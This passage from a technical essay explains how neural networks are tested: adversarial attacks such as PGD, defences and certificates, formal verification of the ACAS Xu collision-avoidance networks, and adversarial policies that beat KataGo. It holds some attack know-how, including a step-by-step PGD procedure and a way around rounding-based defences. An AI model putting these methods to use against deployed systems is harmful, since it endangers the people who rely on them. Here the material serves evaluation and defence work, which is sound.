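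Photographs do not follow a normal distribution, so these distances are only suggestive. The theorem would also apply to a person who mislabelled 1% of the same inputs, so it cannot explain why classifiers are so much easier to fool than people. It also does not predict that the same altered picture will fool several networks.

More recent work looks at how networks store information. A network can represent a property of the input, or feature, as a direction in the space of its internal signals. It often has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call this superposition. Reading off the strength of feature j then gives

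aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the a's are the strengths of the features, the v's are their directions, and the sum covers all the other features. In ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If a hundred unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, giving each a strength of 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as a clearly visible cat might.

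Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to name the class with the most evidence in their input. The task was simple enough to compute the right answer after every change, so there was no oracle problem. When the networks had fewer internal dimensions than classes, the changes found by a search program pointed in almost exactly the direction the formula predicted (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input. The theory also predicted when attacks would transfer between retrained copies of a network. If correlations in the data forced the copies to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks on one copy worked on another, compared with 5% when the features were independent.

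The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlap between classes predicted the side effects of an attack with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy instead of 89.3%. In networks without a narrow layer, a strong penalty on large weights raised the correlation to 0.79, so the effect doesn't depend on that artificial design. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial inputs but isn't necessary.

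Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. They found that training small networks to resist attacks made them store fewer features per dimension. In a real photograph classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and couldn't change it, so the stronger claim remains largely untested. They also suggest that the alterations in the relabelling experiment teach a new network because they activate combinations of features that are useful on ordinary pictures. The experiment is therefore consistent with both superposition and useful patterns that people don't see. Both explanations could be right, since superposition is about how a network stores its features, not which features it learns.

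### Projected gradient descent as a test

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step, using the slope at the original picture. In a network with many kinks, that slope may soon be out of date. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and measures the slope again after each. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write each step as

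δᵗ = proj(δᵗ⁻¹ + α sign(∇L(f(x + δᵗ⁻¹), y)))

where δ is the change to the picture, f the network, L the loss and α the size of a step. For a limit of 8/255 per value and steps of 2/255, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start from a random change in which no value moves by more than 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed picture.
3. Raise each pixel value by 2/255 if that would increase the loss, and lower it by 2/255 if not.
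4. Move any value that is now more than 8/255 from its original back to the limit (this is the projection), and keep every value within the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the classifier's answer has changed.

A brightness value that was originally 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the gradient points upwards, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. Testers often run the procedure several times from different random starts, because a search can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a much better change exists elsewhere.

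The test relies on a metamorphic relation, namely that pictures which look the same to people should get the same answer, so it needs no new labels. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after the attack.

Anyone can check a counterexample that an attack finds, but an attack can miss counterexamples that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value.

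### Defences that only stop the search

Some defences make the gradient useless without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a classifier first rounds every brightness value to the nearest of sixteen levels, spaced 17/255 apart. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD keeps its random starting change, which leaves the classifier's answer the same, and the tester counts the picture as having withstood the attack.

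An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient on a copy of the classifier without the rounding step. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in the direction given by the gradient, about 8 in 17 of them cross a rounding threshold and jump by 17/255, so the average movement is still 8/255. In the linear example above, the score would still move by about 47, so the classifier would pass the test but remain vulnerable to this attack.

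Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that several published defences seemed strong because their gradients were uninformative, and broke them with attacks designed to get around this problem. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, there are more than 3,000 papers on the subject, but it is often unclear which methods work and which only lead to overestimated robustness.

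Even when a defence helps, its measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a defended CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy of about 60% against a one-step attack but less than 50% against the strongest attacks in its comparisons. RobustBench ranks classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD, so that scores are comparable and developers can't choose a weak attack. But an attacker isn't limited to those four, and may do better with a search designed for a particular defence.

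### Adversarial training

The most common defence that survives strong tests is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training program. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

A search such as PGD looks for a change to each training picture that increases the network's loss. The training program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered picture, keeping the original label. It repeats the search each time it uses the picture, because the parameters have changed and the old alteration may no longer cause a misclassification.

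Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step version on handwritten digits, and the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. To check that the search mattered, they trained other networks on digits with random changes of the same maximum size. Those networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the altered digits wrong. Random noise hardly changes the score, so it seldom produces a difficult example to learn from, and random testing fails to find the fault for the same reason. The adversarially trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining errors, so low confidence would not have been a reliable warning.

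The attack used in training has to be strong as well. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and obtained robustness to one-step attacks. Some of their networks did better on attacked pictures than on ordinary ones, although an attack should make a picture harder to classify. The one-step method computes its change from the correct label, and the networks had learned to recognise traces of that label in the change. The score on attacked pictures alone therefore made the defence look better than it was.

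Training against many-step attacks requires much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step search makes each training step take nine times as much computation. The method remains popular, and *Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends it to models that process pictures and text together.

Adversarial training does not guarantee correct classification, even for changes within the chosen limit, because the search may miss the worst one. It may not help at all with changes outside the limit. Zimmerli and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. The classifiers then handled patterns with new shapes but not new colours. An attacker who knows which changes a classifier was trained on can try different ones.

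### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee without examining the inside of the network. Instead of classifying a picture once, the program adds random noise to it many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ in every pixel value. If pA is the probability of the most common class, A, and pB that of the runner-up, B, the answer can't change unless the picture moves by at least

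R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019. R is called the certified radius, and it measures ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap heavily. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance d, then for any network, the probability of A can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the probability of B can't rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). A remains more likely than B as long as the first bound is larger than the second, and solving for d gives the formula for R.

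For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the inverse normal CDF values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is about 1.16. The certificate guarantees that no input change smaller than R alters the classifier's answer, whereas a failed PGD attack leaves open the possibility that another attack would succeed.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a large picture. A change of 8/255 in all 150,528 values has a length of 12.2, more than ten times the radius. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the picture alters each value by less than one brightness level, and it is too small to turn a single pixel from black to white, which takes a length of 1.73. Moving the camera slightly, rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object will usually take the picture well outside the radius. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also hides detail, which makes the noisy copies harder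 to classify.

The certificate also does not show whether the answer is right. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" never changes its answer, so its true radius is unlimited.

The program can only estimate pA from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, unlike an exhaustive proof. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as A, then pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies were classified as A, the radius would rise only to about 1.90, and each picture would need a hundred times as much computation.

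### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench with the best ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust classifier for each dataset. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Dataset | Largest change per value | Defended classifier, ordinary pictures | Defended classifier, under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier, ordinary pictures |
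|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier gets about one in four attacked pictures wrong, and it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary classifier. The ImageNet result of 62.12% is for changes half as large, and would be lower at the CIFAR-10 limit. The newest classifier on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and more robust ones may exist elsewhere.

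Part of the difference in ordinary accuracy comes from comparing networks of different designs. When Bunzel matched each defended ImageNet classifier with an ordinary one of the same design, the defended classifiers were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate, about half the average difference from the best ordinary classifier. Robustness doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. In Goodfellow's experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that accuracy falls because a robust network has to give up some superposition, which leaves room for fewer features. This would fit the larger losses of accuracy on datasets with more classes, but nobody has shown that it is the reason.

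Classifiers defended against small input changes are less accurate on ordinary pictures than undefended ones, but the gap has narrowed. Defended ImageNet classifiers published in 2019 were on average 25 percentage points less accurate than that year's best undefended classifier. For those published in 2024, the gap was about 14 points. On CIFAR-10, it fell from about 12 points to 8.

Larger networks and more data explain some of the progress in robustness, but they look like a very slow way to achieve the rest. Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images. Their best classifier reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They predict from the trend that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with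 current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many. An extrapolation over such a range is very uncertain, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for scale alone to be practical.

People also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures in a small study by the same group. In about one picture in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. One altered horse no longer looked like a horse to human viewers. Changes of 8/255 can therefore alter what such small photographs appear to show, so the metamorphic relation behind the test sometimes fails. A classifier could score 100% only by giving the original label even where people no longer agree with it. The realistic target is closer to 90%, which leaves a gap of about 15 points instead of 25.

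*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that the benefit of more data depended on the type of certified defence. Randomized smoothing improved steadily with more data, but networks whose design limits how fast the output can change eventually gained less from it unless they were also made larger.

Scale seems to help more with changes that people can see. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures, with colour shifts, geometric patterns, added objects, blur and changes of artistic style. These tests did not use gradients, so they are weak evidence about resistance to PGD. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the share of successful attacks, and a tenfold increase in network size with a fall of 13.4 points. The two effects are hard to separate because larger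 networks usually had more data. Selecting the data carefully also seemed to matter, since the most robust model did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many pictures. Six people who classified photographs covered with one of the geometric patterns kept their accuracy above 93% even when the pattern was at its strongest, while several models given the same task were already much less accurate when it was at its faintest.

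## Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance network by proof

Failing to find a wrong answer by attacking an image classifier doesn't show that there are none. For some small networks, a computer can prove whether any input in a given range produces a wrong answer. The best-known example is a research prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its networks take five measurements of two aircraft as input, so people can state in numbers what the output should be in a given situation, which they can't do for the pixels of a photograph.

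### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives its own aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. In the original design, the advisory comes from a large table of scores. Engineers computed the table in advance using dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action in each situation.

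The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement of less than 3 MB that consists of 45 small ReLU networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). The inputs to each network are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. Each network has 300 units in six layers and outputs a score for every advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

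This case is unusual because the target function is a table that already exists, so a tester can look up the right answer at every grid point. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the developers used this to look for regions where the networks represented the table poorly, and changed the training accordingly. In simulations, the networks then performed as well as the table.

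The table has a finite number of entries, but a network accepts any numbers as inputs. Checking every entry therefore leaves almost all possible inputs untested, and the networks' outputs between the grid points and beyond them remain unknown. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous network.

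### From a question to linear constraints

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, answers questions of the form "does any input in this box give a forbidden advisory?" A box is a range for each input. The program treats the input, the output and the values inside the network as unknowns, and looks for numbers that satisfy all of these constraints:

- Each input lies within its range.
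- Each unit's weighted sum z follows from the outputs of the previous layer.
- Each unit is either on, with z at least 0 and an output of z, or off, with z at most 0 and an output of 0.
- The output is forbidden. For example, "clear of conflict has the lowest score" becomes four inequalities, one for each of the other advisories.

If such numbers exist, they include a counterexample; otherwise, the property holds for every input in the box. All the constraints are linear except the choice between on and off, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, handles linear constraints well.

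A network of two units is small enough to check by hand. Its units output max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the network adds them to give y, so it computes |x|. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 and an output of 1.5 or more is forbidden. There are four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
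| On | On | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

No case allows an output of 1.5, so the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1. But each extra unit can double the number of cases, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off.

Reluplex avoids most of these cases by letting a unit break the ReLU rule temporarily. Katz and colleagues use the same two-unit network to ask whether an input x from 0 to 1 can give an output y from 0.5 to 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. It raises y to 0.5, which requires the first unit to output 0.5. That unit's weighted sum is still 0, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second unit's sum becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0. Reluplex has now found a valid input without considering any cases separately.

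The program splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when a unit has needed repair several times. It also calculates limits on each weighted sum as it goes, and if a unit's sum can't fall below zero, that unit is always on. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

These shortcuts can't help with every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues prove this by turning logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make them all true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

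1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and it needs only one ReLU unit. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the verifier has to determine whether the total can reach the number of clauses. A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A program that could verify every ReLU network quickly would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

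### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2. Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
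| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | False |
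| 9. Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

Each situation is defined by exact ranges of the network's inputs. In property 3, for example, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more.

The clearest fault was a violation of property 8, which covers an intruder behind and to the right on nearly the same heading. The aircraft won't lose vertical separation for about 100 seconds, so there is no reason to start a new turn, but after about 11 hours Reluplex found an input for which the network recommended one. Katz and colleagues don't print the input's values, but they report that the network and the table disagreed there. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned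 to retrain the network.

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The property therefore needed correcting, rather than the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may favour another turn even when the intruder is far away.

Reluplex was also used to check whether small changes to an input could alter the advisory, as attacks on image classifiers alter the label by slightly changing the image. For three of five arbitrary inputs, it proved that no change of up to 0.1 in each value altered the advisory. For each of the other two, it found a change of at most 0.05 in each value that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 did. Proofs covering larger changes took much longer, and for one input the time rose from 6 seconds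 for changes of up to 0.01 to about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

The best current tools use bound propagation, which calculates a range for each unit's output instead of exact values. In the two-unit network, if x is between −1 and 1, each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so y must be between 0 and 2. This takes only one pass through the network, but the range is too wide to rule out an output of 1.5 because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two units can't both output 1 for the same x.

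Branch-and-bound deals with this by dividing the problem:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole box.
2. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the property holds there.
3. If not, divide the box in two, or treat one unit as on in one branch and off in the other.
4. Repeat for each part until a proof covers all of them or a counterexample turns up.

If the box is split at x = 0, then in each half one of the units always outputs 0. This lowers the upper bound on y from 2 to 1, which proves the property.

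Better bounds need fewer divisions. Instead of a fixed number, a tool can use a straight line as the upper limit for each unit. If the weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the units output at most (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Because the network adds the two outputs, the x terms in the bounds cancel, giving y ≤ 1 without dividing the box.

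*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a yearly contest between neural network verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple program, which runs an attack to look for a counterexample and then calculates bounds without branching, solved 1,551.

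The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table gives some of the results:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Most answered by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 62 |
| Database and video-streaming tools | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
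| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 178 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex took about 50 hours to check property 6 alone. The tools found 47 counterexamples. The contest applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues left out, so these are not 47 new faults.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some networks with few inputs were easy to verify despite having millions of parameters, while the picture classifiers were harder, even though each question covered only tiny changes to a single picture. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets of picture questions, had also removed the easiest pictures. The contest report describes CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to make proofs easier. With changes of up to 8/255 per value, the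 better of two had a proven accuracy of 35.49%, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 57.19%. The most robust classifier on RobustBench has an accuracy of 75.28% under attack, but this is an upper limit on its robust accuracy because attacks can miss changes that cause errors. The 35.49% and 75.28% figures come from different networks, so the gap between them reflects the accuracy lost by training for proof as well as the weakness of attacks as evidence.

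Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The organisers also face an oracle problem, because they usually don't know the right answers. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it, but if every tool wrongly claims a proof, nobody will notice. To catch such errors, the contest includes networks made from logic puzzles with known answers, and others with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

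### Collisions despite correct advisories

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories, and each turn changes the networks' next inputs. Engineers call this a closed loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole system was safe under ideal conditions. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

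The researchers started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. For each one, they worked out where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. When they found a collision, they replayed it on the original system, without rounding.

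The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one collision, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get away. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

A third collision may have come from the way the inputs represent direction. An intruder directly behind the aircraft can have a direction of either −180 or 180 degrees, the two ends of the input's range. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the input jumped from one end to the other, though the physical situation had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

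Random testing finds such cases much less efficiently. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at constant vertical separation and another 150 million in which the separation was closing. About one in 88,000 of the first group ended in a collision, but only about one in 21 million of the second. A single batch of 1.5 million from the second group would probably contain no collisions. The backward search also found collisions in which the system's own aircraft flew much faster, up to 964 feet per second compared with 343 in the random tests with closing separation.

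Bak and Tran proved safety for a version that always rounds its inputs, provided the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Rounding makes the networks behave like a large table again, which leaves no gaps between grid points to check. But the proof doesn't cover the original system, and the required speed is higher than an airliner's normal cruising speed.

Bak and Tran didn't run the same encounters with the original table, so these collisions don't show that the networks copied it badly. The table's advisories may well lead to some of the same collisions. An aircraft too slow to escape, for example, would probably need an earlier warning from either system.

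An intruder's pilot can influence the network's inputs by choosing the aircraft's speed and heading, which also affect its distance and direction. A hostile pilot could use a search like this one to plan an approach, and wouldn't need to manoeuvre, since every intruder in the search flew straight.

### Rounding errors in proofs

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while subtracting first gives 1. The output of a network can therefore depend on the order in which the computer adds its terms, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program on the aircraft.

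Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this problem occurs in practice. They efficiently found inputs that disproved a verifier's claims about a trained network. They also designed networks that made another verifier give wrong results, so a dishonest supplier could in principle obtain a false guarantee. They concluded that a verifier must model rounding exactly or allow for the largest error it could cause.

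Reluplex doesn't meet this standard. It regularly checks its accumulated rounding error and corrects it if it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct proof. The 2026 competition tests each counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment. If an output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that borderline cases could still give different results on another system.

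### Properties need definitions

Verification also requires someone to write the property to be proved as a formula. "If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, turn strongly right" is easy to express this way because distance, direction and heading are inputs to the network, but no one can write a similar formula for the pixels that show a cat.

The usual substitute is to prove that the answer stays the same for small changes to one particular picture. A more ambitious approach in the competition uses a second network to generate the pictures. In one set of questions, these are camera images of a vehicle ahead. The generator receives the vehicle's distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and the verifier checks that another network recovers roughly the right distance from the image. Because there are only five inputs, the property can cover a range of scenes.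 However, it covers only pictures the generator can produce, and because the generator is itself a learned approximator, those pictures may leave out the unusual scenes that matter most.

Rules about how outputs should change avoid some of this difficulty. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of the properties specified for these networks require the estimate to move in a particular direction as sensor readings change. A verifier can prove that a network satisfies this kind of rule, called a metamorphic relation, without knowing the part's true remaining life.

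### Declared operating ranges

Every proof applies to a stated range of inputs, and aviation regulators are beginning to ask for something similar. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened its first consultation on artificial intelligence in November 2025. The proposal sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

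In a 2026 paper for an international aviation meeting, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". That evidence includes written requirements, verification, robustness testing and performance monitoring. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the developer must also define an operational design domain for the learned component, meaning the conditions it has to work under.

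For ACAS Xu, such a declaration could be a short list of input ranges: a distance of up to 60,760 feet, any direction and heading, and a speed of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for its own aircraft and up to 1,200 for the intruder. With so few inputs, a simple check could detect when one falls outside its range. But the collisions Bak and Tran found happened within these ranges. A developer could declare narrower ranges to make a proof possible, but a declaration that excluded slow aircraft would be of little use for most drones.

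A proof can show that a network never gives a particular advisory in a particular situation, but it doesn't explain why, so it also may not satisfy critics who want to understand how a system reaches its decisions. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA objects to "black box" systems whose processing people can't follow.

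## Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

It is hard to prove that a Go program will behave correctly, because its network is far larger than those of ACAS Xu and nobody can write down which moves are good. But every finished game has a clear winner, so a tester can train a second program to beat the first and study how it wins. Researchers trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. These opponents beat KataGo almost every time but lose to most amateurs.

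In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid or passing. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

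### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a board position as input and has two main outputs, which share most of their layers. The policy network gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value network estimates the chance of winning.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It adds one position at a time, and each addition counts as a visit. To decide where to add the next one, it walks down the tree, and at each of KataGo's turns it picks the move c with the highest score

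V(c) + α π(c) √N / (1 + n(c))

where V(c) is the average value estimate of the positions already explored after that move, π(c) is the move's policy probability, n(c) is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all the alternatives together, and α is a constant. At the opponent's turns it picks the best move for the opponent in a similar way. KataGo then usually plays the move with the most visits.

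The search therefore depends heavily on the network it is supposed to check. Suppose α is 1, move A has a policy probability of 0.9 and a value of 0.6, and move B has a policy probability of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.5. If no other move is worth considering, the search visits A about 250 times before first trying B. If B's probability is 0.001, the search visits A nearly 12,000 times first.

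Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it uses only its policy network, without search. They consider it superhuman above 128 visits per move.

### Positions that self-play leaves out

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy network towards the moves that the tree search preferred, and the value network towards the actual results. The search plays better than the policy network alone, so copying it improves the network and makes the next games better. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games.

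KataGo trains on positions that arise when it plays itself. Suppose its value network wrongly rates an unusual kind of position as safe for Black. The copy playing White uses the same network, so it also rates the position as bad for White and is unlikely to play towards it. If such a position arises by accident, White may well miss the winning move, and Black's win then seems to confirm the wrong estimate. Self-play can therefore preserve an error for as long as both copies share it.

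There were theoretical reasons to expect self-play to produce robust programs. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play can cycle through strategies without converging in non-transitive games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. However, Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger, so a program at KataGo's level should rarely lose to weak opponents.

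### Training an adversary against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues tested this by training an adversary whose only goal was to beat KataGo, the victim. The procedure was as follows:

1. Freeze the victim, so that it cannot learn from its losses.
2. Give the adversary a small network with random starting parameters.
3. Let the two play each other, and train the adversary only on data from its own turns, so that it doesn't learn to imitate the victim.
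4. Whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where the victim is to move, query the victim's policy network and sample a move from its output.
5. Once the adversary wins more than half of its games, replace the victim with a stronger version.

Step 4 is the main difference from self-play. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent plays as well as the searcher, so it rejects any trap that a good player would avoid. The adversary's search models how the victim actually plays, so a bad move scores highly if the victim responds to it badly.

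Step 5 solves the problem that a random network loses almost every game against a strong one and has few wins to learn from. The adversary first played against earlier versions of KataGo. In the longer of the two main training runs, it then faced the newest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move, and had to win 75% of its games before each increase. It could also learn from lost games by predicting other facts about the game, such as which player would own each point at the end.

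The attacker needs to run a copy of KataGo on positions of their choice but doesn't need its parameters, unlike someone using gradients to attack an image classifier. The adversary can only place stones or pass, so the attack surface is very narrow. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and its network takes about 1/48 as much computation per position as KataGo's.

The result of each game serves as the test oracle, but an adversary could also win by being the better player. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much computation the adversary needed and checked whether weak players could beat it.

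### Losing by passing

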